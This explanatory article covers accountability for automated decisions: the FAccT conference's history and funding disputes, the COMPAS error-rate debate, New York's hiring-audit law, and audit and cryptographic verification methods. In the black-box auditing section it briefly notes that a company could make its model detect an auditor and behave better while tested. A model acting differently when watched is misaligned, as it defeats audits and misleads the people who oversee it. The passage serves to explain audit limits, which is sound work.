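# Accountability and explanation for automated decisions in medicine, finance, driving and security

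## What is an accountable automated decision, and how did the movement for it begin?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a situation that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, police forces to pick out people for closer attention, and carmakers to control when a vehicle brakes. Such a decision is accountable if somebody has to explain and justify it to others, who can question the answer and impose consequences. Since 2014 a research community has worked on the problem under the name "fairness, accountability and transparency". Its main meeting is the yearly Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. FAccT's description of its purpose lists credit,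 insurance, healthcare, parole, social security and immigration among the decisions at stake, and leaves open whether people should hand such decisions to computers at all.

### From data to a yes or no

Most of these systems reach a yes or no in two steps. A model computes a number, and a rule turns the number into an action. A lender makes a convenient example (the figures here are invented). The lender has records of past loans and knows which borrowers defaulted. A statistical procedure looks for the weights that best fit those records, and suppose it arrives at this:

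z = −3 + 2D + 0.6M − 0.1Y

D is the share of an applicant's income that goes to debts, M is the number of recently missed payments, and Y is the years in the current job. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a number between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the probability of default. An applicant with D = 0.45, M = 2 and Y = 1 has z = −1, which gives a score, p, of about 0.27.

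The lender also needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision, and cannot set one from the records of past loans alone. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $2,000, lending is profitable on average when 500(1 − p) is more than 2,000p, which means the probability of default, p, must be below 0.20. The lender therefore refuses this applicant, whose p is 0.27. If the file had shown one missed payment instead of two, p would have been about 0.17 and the lender would have approved the loan, so if the second missed payment was a clerical error, that error caused the refusal.

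That sum counts only the lender's money. Suppose the lender also put a price of $500 on the harm of turning away someone who would have repaid. Lending to a good borrower is now worth $1,000, the threshold rises to one third, and the same applicant with the same score gets the loan. Diakopoulos (2016), in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that tuning a classifier to make fewer mistakes of one type increases mistakes of the other, so designers who tune it are making a value judgement about whose errors matter more. One of his examples is a Boston man whose driving licence a system wrongly flagged as fraudulent, and who could not work until someone corrected the mistake.

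A yes or no also leaves out most of what the model computed. Applicants who score 0.21 and 0.90 get the same refusal, although the first was just over the threshold. Unless the law requires more, neither learns the score, the threshold, the weights or the input data, and they may never find out that a model was involved.

Many automated systems don't give a yes or no. Diakopoulos points out that algorithms also prioritize, link and filter things, and that often a human operator makes the final decision after the system has influenced them. A ranking can have the same effect as a refusal, since a hospital with ten beds has none for the patient ranked eleventh.

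### Who answers, and to whom

The definition of accountability that best fits these cases comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan example, the actor is the lender. The lender is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, though a different company, the developer, may have built it. The forum could be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman. An applicant who can only complain to a call centre has no forum in Bovens's sense, because the call centre cannot judge the lender or impose consequences on it.

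Accountability mostly happens after a decision has been made. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides it into steps, starting with the actor giving reasons, followed by a debate in which the forum can press for more. The process can stall at the first step.

Transparency, which people often confuse with accountability, means making information about a system available: its existence, data, code, performance or rules. Diakopoulos says it can help bring about accountability, but he thinks publishing complete source code is overkill in most cases. Carmakers disclose crash-test results without disclosing how they engineered the car, and a town can publish a restaurant's inspection score without its recipes. A lender that published its error rates would likewise be more transparent, but it would still owe nothing to any particular person it had misjudged.

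An explanation is narrower than accountability. It is an account that a person can understand of which factors led to a particular decision and how. The applicant above might receive a good explanation ("two missed payments") and still find nobody with the power to correct the file.

Legal liability is different because it determines who must pay for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* argues that writers often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. An insurer can compensate a victim without anyone explaining what went wrong, and a lender that lawfully refuses a loan can still owe the applicant an explanation.

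### Why the workings stay hidden

The forum can learn little from its questions if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of this opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill among the people examining the system, and the nature of machine learning at the scale organisations use it. A model is opaque when the people concerned cannot follow its workings, whether because of secrecy, complexity or both.

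The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Legal action can overcome secrecy. Diakopoulos recounts a 1992 American case in which a plaintiff forced the Federal Highway Administration to reveal how it weighted the factors in its safety ratings of carriers. But American freedom-of-information rules do not require an agency to create a document, so if a program infers a person's race in memory, uses it and never saves it, a request will not reveal it. Where the obstacle is a lack of skill, an expert can read the code on the public's behalf. Complexity is harder to remedy. Anyone can trace how each of the four numbers in the lender's formula affects the outcome, but a large neural network may have billions of numbers, and an engineer with full access to them still cannot tell from them why one applicant failed.

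### Roots

Concern about automated decisions is much older than the present movement. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. It also gave people the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind an automated result used against them. Later European law took up this idea in different words.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. First, so many people build a system that no single person seems to have caused any harm it does. Second, people accept bugs as inevitable. Third, they blame the computer. Fourth, software firms claim ownership of their programs but decline liability for what the programs do. None of these barriers depends on machine learning, and at least the first and fourth would remain even if a model came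 with a flawless explanation.

In 2008, the American law professor Danielle Citron called for "technological due process" in automated government decisions. Due process is the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes something away. Citron argued that people lose this protection when software cuts off a benefit or puts a name on a watch list and the agency cannot say which rule the program applied. She wanted such systems to keep audit trails.

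### A workshop, some principles and a conference

The movement under its present name began with President Obama's request, at the start of 2014, for a 90-day review of "big data". The first workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, was part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and its call takes the resulting White House report as its starting point. The report warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate without anybody intending it, and that an "impenetrable set of algorithms" threatened people's autonomy. It called for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. In response, the organisers asked engineers whether a classifier could stay accurate while its makers removed discriminatory bias, and whether it could be both expressive and easy to interpret. They also asked whether it would still work once the public knew which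 signals it relied on, and whether there was a practical way to test an existing system against a policy.

The workshop series moved between machine-learning and data-mining conferences over the following years. Researchers around it also wrote a short code, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, for developers and product managers. It defines accountability as an obligation to report, explain or justify algorithmic decision-making and to mitigate its harms, and it names five principles:

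- **Responsibility:** somebody has the authority to deal with bad effects on people or society in good time. The version on The Living Library adds that this is not a statement about legal responsibility; the point is redress and the power to change things from inside.
- **Explainability:** the people affected can get an account of the decision in ordinary language.
- **Accuracy:** the organisation finds and records the sources of error.
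- **Auditability:** outsiders can examine how the system behaves.
- **Fairness:** the system does not produce discriminatory results.

The text in the OECD's entry for *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* also rules out "The algorithm did it" as an excuse, which Nissenbaum had described twenty years earlier as the third barrier to accountability. But the principles meet only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. They give organisations duties and let outsiders inspect the algorithms, but they provide no forum that could punish an organisation for ignoring them.

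The ACM's American and European policy councils issued a joint statement on 25 May 2017, which ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) reproduces. It has seven principles: awareness of possible bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Under the third, institutions should answer for the decisions of their algorithms "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how those algorithms work. This separates accountability from explanation, which the statement only encourages institutions to provide. Under the statement, regulators should encourage ways to question a decision and obtain redress.

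The workshop became a separate conference, FAT\*, held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The asterisk stood for any field that might join. According to its press release, the conference expected more than 450 attendees, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. One prize went to a mathematical paper on how much accuracy a classifier loses when its binary decisions must be fair, and another to a study of the risk scores that help screen calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference joined the ACM in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT right after the 2020 meeting.

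It has grown a great deal since. The June 2026 conference in Montréal received 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026). The largest group of accepted papers, 115, was mainly about evaluation. Another 78 were about people's experiences of and interactions with systems, 40 about power and practice, 32 about how organisations build and deploy systems, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about normative foundations.

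### What the field has studied

The best evidence on the movement's early priorities is an insider study, *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which classified the conference's 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021 by subject. Fairness came up in 69% of them, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17% (a paper could count under several headings). Most of the fairness work dealt with differences in outcomes between social groups, and little of it with whether the procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, which are ways for organisations to govern themselves. Laufer and colleagues found the literature "largely silent" on regulation and on how to enforce compliance, and so on the missing half of Bovens's relation.

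The papers also drew on a narrow range of data. Seventy-five used existing datasets, and two public ones, Adult Income and COMPAS, accounted for over a third of the uses they reported. COMPAS contains the criminal risk scores at the centre of a well-known dispute about fairness. Only 23 papers, about a tenth of the total, used original real-world data.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed the community. Respondents rated algorithm development highly for intellectual merit but clearly lower for its effect on the world, and some complained of an echo chamber with American assumptions. The survey deserves less weight because only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied. None of the 54 who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian, but the survey cannot show whether the community leans that far or whether only part of it answered.

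Some of this has changed. Accountability received more attention in every year of the study, and the 2026 programme has areas for power and for lived experience. The share of papers on law has changed less. Laufer and colleagues classed 9.9% of the early papers as law, and about 9% of the 2026 papers focused mainly on law and policy, though the two classification schemes do not match exactly.

### Money and influence

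Google and Facebook helped pay for the 2018 conference, and criticism began almost at once. In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, Benthall noted that few papers took on the large technology companies directly, while many examined city governments' software. He saw well-meaning people looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. One talk reported that commercial face recognition worked worst on darker-skinned women, and the speakers proudly added that some companies had since improved their products. Some in the audience wondered whether better surveillance was worth celebrating.

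Young, Katell and Krafft went further in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022) and compared the field to tobacco-funded health research. Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Pymetrics funded the university team and set the scope of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit found that the software met the American rule of thumb for hiring, under which no group's selection rate should fall below four fifths of the highest group's. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited".

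The auditors had disclosed all these ties in print, and Young and colleagues concede that an independent team might have reached the same result. They still object because they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. But they cannot show from one case how much company money has biased the field's findings in general. Reviews of many trials provide such evidence for medicine, while Young and colleagues rely on the analogy with medicine, FAccT's sponsor list and its organisers' affiliations.

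Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, examined the conference's 2022 accounts at its request. Sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of the conference's $786,500 in expenses, and 71% of the sponsorship money came from companies. Registration fees brought in $187,000. A quarter of the steering committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor. Barocas and Hildebrandt worry that sponsorship could distort research agendas, give sponsors unearned legitimacy, and expose the conference to coercion, because it would find it hard to refuse a demand from a sponsor whose money it needs. But they also take seriously the argument that sponsorship keeps fees down for students and civil society groups. Foundations are not obviously a better source, since they often invest in the same companies, and an academic conference that turns to them competes with front-line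 organisations for grants.

CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* reports that the conference suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021, after the company fired two leading researchers on AI ethics. In 2022 the steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors. The conference accepted $75,000 that year from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt admit that such votes may exclude only firms with a recent scandal.

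Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and they pay into a general fund without choosing what it supports. Two objections from the steering committee force a vote on a sponsor. Top-level sponsors pay $75,000 and receive logo placement, spoken thanks, up to eight free registrations and access to a list of attendees who have agreed to share their details. These rules protect the programme from sponsors' influence, but they would not have applied to the Pymetrics audit, where the money went to the researchers. To address that kind of payment, the conference has asked authors since 2022 to disclose their funding.

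*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports on an online poll in the summer of 2025 in which 128 people voted on statements about the conference. The poll found no consensus on how much corporate money is acceptable, but 72% rejected ending financial support for attendees as a way to rely less on sponsors. The voters were self-selected and made up about 6.5% of the conference's main online channel.

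Pressure has come from the ACM as well as from companies. In 2023 the executive committee of its FAccT conference published a statement on AI policy, which more than 250 people signed. The committee told policymakers that tools for safer systems already existed and asked them to use those tools. In its next statement, published on 24 May 2024 and focused on AI in warfare, the committee cited reports that the Israeli army had used AI to select over 37,000 bombing targets in Gaza, with human officers spending about 20 seconds on each (FAccT, 2024). Four days later, after public and private responses, the committee withdrew the statement, apologised and added a call for an end to the invasion.

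The ACM then told the committee to take the statement down, and in July said it would not approve the 2025 conference until the committee did. In its account of the dispute, FAccT objects that the ACM's policy on public statements dated only from that April, that nobody had told the conference about it, and that the ACM explicitly extended it to conferences in June, after the statement had appeared. The committee replaced the statement with its account and agreed with the steering committee to discuss becoming independent or finding another legal backer. The conference still met under the ACM's name in 2026.

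## What can be checked without an explanation?

In its 2017 statement, the ACM held that institutions should be accountable for their algorithms' decisions even where nobody can explain a decision in detail. Outsiders can still check some things without such an explanation. They can count a system's mistakes and see whom they affect, send in auditors, and demand records of which rule an organisation applied. New York City's audit law for hiring software has been in force since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how such audits work in practice.

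### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a court uses a score to label defendants as high or low risk, and someone later checks who reoffended. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who were labeled high risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who were labeled low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffended. A defendant who does not reoffend has reason to care about the FPR, while a judge looking at a high score will want to know the PPV.

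These rates became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so the reporters compared its scores with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they got two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept only the scores given before trial, matched the people scored to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

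| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to label black defendants higher risk as white defendants. It rated almost half of the white defendants who did reoffend as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

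Northpointe replied that its score met a different standard, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants of either race reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this standard predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group, and COMPAS met that standard too. ProPublica answered that such a test might serve judges well, but that things looked very different to a defendant whom COMPAS had wrongly classed as a future criminal.

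Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova showed that they could hardly have come out otherwise, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p (the base rate) reoffends. The score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. By the definition of predictive value, for every person it flags correctly it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

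FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so there are 500 reoffenders. The score flags 300 of them, and a PPV of 0.6 means that it flags 500 people in all. It therefore wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The score flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 300 people in all, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who did not reoffend, a rate of about 0.17. The calculation doesn't use the score's formula, so any score with the same PPV and FNR in both groups would produce this gap, including one that no human could interpret.

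A court could still decide to close the gap, but doing so has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS kept the same predictive value for both races (predictive parity), lowering the black false positive rate to the white one would raise the black false negative rate from 28% to about 70%, so most black reoffenders would be labelled low risk. Alternatively, the court could set a different cut-off for each race. Both error rates could then be equal across races, and Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be the best option in some cases, but two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

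Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A score can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can approximately meet them only if one of those conditions approximately holds. The theorem covers any method of assigning risk, so it applies to an experienced judge's estimates as well as to software.

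### What an unequal error rate proves

The identity shows that a difference in base rates is enough to produce unequal error rates. It doesn't rule out other causes of the gap in Broward County or show that the gap is harmless.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this difficulty infra-marginality. When one group has a higher false positive rate, the court may be holding that group to a lower threshold, which is discrimination, or it may be applying the same threshold to a group with a higher base rate, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The rate can also improve when nobody benefits and some people are harmed. Suppose the police needlessly arrest another 500 harmless people from the first group above, and the score correctly rates all of them as low risk. The number wrongly flagged is still 200, but the number who did not reoffend rises from 500 to 1,000, so the false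 positive rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

The base rate may also be wrong. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If officers watch one group more closely, they catch more of its reoffenders and its recorded base rate rises, which under the formula means more false positives. A developer can do similar damage by predicting the wrong thing, as when an American health algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for illness. A regulator cannot tell from the 45% and 23% figures alone whether any injustice lies in the policing, the choice of target, the data that went into the score or the cut-off.

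Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk label. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that to 1.72 times. Those factors explain part of the gap, though prior offences come from the same police records.

Sometimes the statistics are enough to identify a fault. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk (8 or above) reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of the women. A high score therefore overstated a woman's risk, which is a failure by the standard Northpointe itself had defended. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. The difference between the sexes got much less attention than race, although *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical argument against using equal false positive rates as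 a measure of fairness, notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races.

Counting also needs good data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reported a mistake in how the reporters had built the files ProPublica published three years earlier. Their two-year cut-off had removed too few reoffenders. Correcting this lowered the reoffending rate for the whole sample from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction affects the predictive values in the table above, but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

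ProPublica could look up what happened to people with high risk scores because many of them went free. A lender, however, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot compute its false positive rate from its own records. To measure that rate, it would have to approve some applicants whom its model rejects and see whether they repay.

### New York's audit law

Employers have the same gap in their records, because they don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software, avoids the problem because its audits count only who is selected. The city enacted it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use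 such a tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how the auditor has to calculate impact ratios. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each by the highest rate gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. For tools that only score people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor repeats this for race and for combinations of race and sex. A ratio under 0.8 would breach the four-fifths rule of thumb that Pymetrics passed, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

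In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators pose as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Wright and colleagues explain that the 95% of employers with no posted audit may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things, and two companies could use identical software while only one of them needs an audit. An employer that posts nothing might therefore have no such tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, or be hiding an audit, an ambiguity the paper calls "null compliance".

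A company can save money by not publishing an audit with bad impact ratios. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case. That incentive may explain why 96% of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, since the companies that published were probably the ones with good ratios.

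Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and found 116 audits. In 53% of these, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this is compatible with the earlier figure. More worryingly, they found that many of the ratios mean little, because in 83% of the audits the auditors had left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose that in the example above another 25 people applied whose sex nobody recorded. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 40/125, or 0.32, if the tool rejected them all, and 65/125, or 0.52, if it advanced them all. With the men's rate fixed at 0.5, the reported ratio of 0.8 could be anything from 0.64 to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the numbers and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. When they assumed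 that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits barely involved the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores do not discriminate, so such an audit will come out well whether or not the software discriminates. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and different jobs, and an employer can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Four companies (JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington) appear to have posted audits of HireVue's tools that drew on the same underlying analyses.

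Pooling results across jobs can completely hide discrimination. In an invented example, a hiring tool advances 40 of 50 white applicants and 48 of 80 black applicants for one job, a ratio of 0.75. For a more competitive job, it advances 10 of 50 white applicants and 2 of 20 black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule. Across the two jobs combined, however, the tool advances 50 of 100 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found real hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

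Using the median causes a similar problem. If half of each group scores above it, the published ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% may still interview almost nobody from one group.

### Who checks the audits?

Enforcement depends on complaints, which is a problem when applicants don't know whether a tool has scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems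 at the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These poor results don't show that auditing cannot work. A department that finds one problem where another office finds seventeen has a staffing or training problem, and that can change. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including having companies demonstrate their tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the department had a bigger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, whose early priorities included algorithmic decision-making. Better staff could catch fake test data, but they could do little about employers who exempt themselves, because the rules allow it.

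Local Law 144 leaves the consequences of an audit's findings to discrimination law, especially the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended them. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that the Trump administration is attacking that doctrine. Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, says that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An impact ratio cannot show this, because a tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 in every group while measuring nothing.

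### What an auditor can learn by querying the model

Most employers lease their hiring tools. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. The auditor may still be able to send the model inputs and examine its outputs, which is known as query access or black-box access.

An auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and see whether the score changes. Researchers tested commercial face recognition on photographs whose correct answers they already knew, so they could count errors without the companies' help.

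Testing a model with queries can miss rare faults. Suppose a lender's model contains a bad rule that affects one applicant in 10,000, perhaps people with a particular combination of postcode and employer. An auditor who submits 1,000 randomly chosen applications has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of triggering the rule at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes around 30,000 queries, and a single odd refusal among that many answers would be easy to overlook. If the model is simple enough to read, someone with access to the code might see the rule in a minute.

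The auditor also has to trust that the model being tested is the model in use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly while it lasted, and a company that can recognise an auditor's account could similarly make its model behave better during an audit. Even an honest company may answer queries with a newer version of the model, or return a raw score when the harm comes from the threshold that the deployer applies to it. And because invented applicants have no real outcomes, an auditor can measure how often the model rejects them but not how often those rejections are wrong.

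In a 2024 FAccT paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to a model's internal workings and to outside documents, such as details of the training data and the developer's own test results. Companies object that this exposes trade secrets, and Casper and colleagues suggest secure on-site access as one answer. For the tools covered by Local Law 144, the documents might matter more than the internals, because an auditor who knew what the vendor had trained its model to predict could ask Burrows's question about the job.

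### Records that the organisation writes itself

Some of those documents now have standard forms. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document published with a model. It describes the model's intended uses, which uses are out of scope, what data went into training and testing, and how well the model performs for different groups of people. One of their sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, breaks down the error rates by age and gender. A hospital considering buying a diagnostic tool could learn from such a card that nobody had tested the tool on children.

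A model card describes a product but cannot cover how each buyer uses it, which is the subject of an impact assessment. Before deployment, the organisation writes down what the system will decide, whom it could harm and how to deal with that harm. Canada has required impact assessments from federal departments since 2019. Officials fill in a questionnaire, and their answers place the project on one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring heavier duties, up to leaving the final decision to a human. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a position paper by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, also calls for impact assessments, but as one safeguard alongside due process for the people affected.

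The organisation under scrutiny writes these records itself, so it can leave out a harm it would rather not discuss, or leave out a whole system. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and the March 2026 report listed more tools than ever. According to City & State (2026), the state comptroller criticised the city that summer for relying on agencies to say what they use. Such records are still of some use to a forum in Bovens's sense. For example, if a lender wrote in 2024 that its model was unsuitable for people without a credit history, then used it on them in 2025, a court could ask the lender why.

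### Proving which rule was applied

A sceptical applicant may want more than the lender's word. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, proposes a way for an organisation to prove that it applied one fixed rule to everybody while keeping the rule secret. They call this goal procedural regularity. One of their examples is the American visa lottery, whose results the State Department cancelled in 2011 after a programming error made the draw far from random.

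The method relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the sender fixes the contents now and can reveal them later, nobody can read them in the meantime, and the sender cannot swap them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Applied to the lender with the four-number formula, the protocol would go roughly like this:

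1. Before any applications arrive, the lender fixes its rule, including the weights and the threshold. It combines the rule with a long random number, runs both through a hash function (a program that turns any text into a short string of characters) and publishes the string. Outsiders cannot work back from the string to the rule, and the lender cannot find a second rule that produces the same string.
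2. For each applicant, the lender makes another commitment in the same way, this time to the data in the file: the debt share, the missed payments and the years in the job. It gives the applicant the data and the random number, so that she can check that this really is what the lender has sealed.
3. The lender computes the decision and produces a zero-knowledge proof of one statement: the rule sealed in the first string, applied to the data sealed in the second, gives "refuse".
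4. The applicant, or anyone helping her, runs a public checking program on the two strings, the decision and the proof. If the lender used another threshold for her, the proof will fail. Since every applicant checks against the same first string, they all know that they faced the same rule.
5. If there is a lawsuit, a judge can order the lender to open the first commitment in private. The judge can then read the rule and confirm that it is the one the lender used at the time.

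Step 3 can work without revealing the weights. In one common approach, the lender's software rewrites the whole calculation as a long list of simple equations and seals every intermediate value. The checker then tests the equations at random points that the lender could not predict. If any part of the calculation were false, the equations would fail at almost every point. The lender also mixes in random values that cancel out in the test, so the numbers the checker sees carry no information about the weights.

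A lottery needs one more step, because an official who controls the random numbers could rerun the draw until a friend wins. To prevent this, the agency commits to its own secret random number in advance and combines it with one that it cannot control, such as the result of a public dice roll held after entries close.

The protocol does not detect the clerical error that added a second missed payment to the applicant's file. The lender commits to its rule, seals the file with two missed payments, computes a score of 0.27 and refuses her. The proof is valid because the lender applied the rule it committed to, even though the number of missed payments was wrong. She may spot the mistake because she can see her file, but the proof does not show that this number, rather than her debts, made the difference.

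A lender could also commit to an outrageous rule, such as refusing everyone over 60 or one particular named person, and prove that it followed the rule faithfully. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggested proving further properties of the secret rule, for instance that it ignores a certain input. *FairProof*, a 2024 paper by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, builds on this idea. It describes a system that proves to a customer that a confidential neural network gives people similar to that customer the same treatment. Somebody still has to choose which property to prove, and people can disagree greatly about that, as the mathematics of false positives has already shown. The proof also doesn't cover what happens outside the calculation. The lender's staff might discourage some people from applying, or quietly approve a refused friend by hand.

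The protocol solves a narrow problem very well. It would be most useful where the rule is public or a trusted body has approved it, and people fear that officials will make exceptions. Lotteries, tax audits and school admissions fit that description better than hiring, where people usually complain about the rule itself.

### The institution around the model

The checks described so far measure only the system. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues argued that this is a mistake. Computer scientists tend to isolate a component, specify its inputs and outputs, and ignore the rest. But Selbst and his colleagues say fairness is a property of courts, employers and other institutions, so a researcher who studies only the model leaves out most of what determines whether people are treated fairly. They call this the framing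 trap. For example, whatever a risk score's error rates are, whether defendants go to prison depends on how judges use it.

Chouldechova's figures show that the same model can affect defendants differently depending on how a court uses its score. Suppose a court gives every high-risk defendant the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average gap in sentence between the races is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With the COMPAS rates and a range of 0 to 12 months, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months longer on average. If the court uses the score only to choose between 10 and 12 months, the gap shrinks to less than two weeks. If high-risk defendants get a place on a drug treatment programme instead of a longer sentence, a false positive may benefit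 the defendant.

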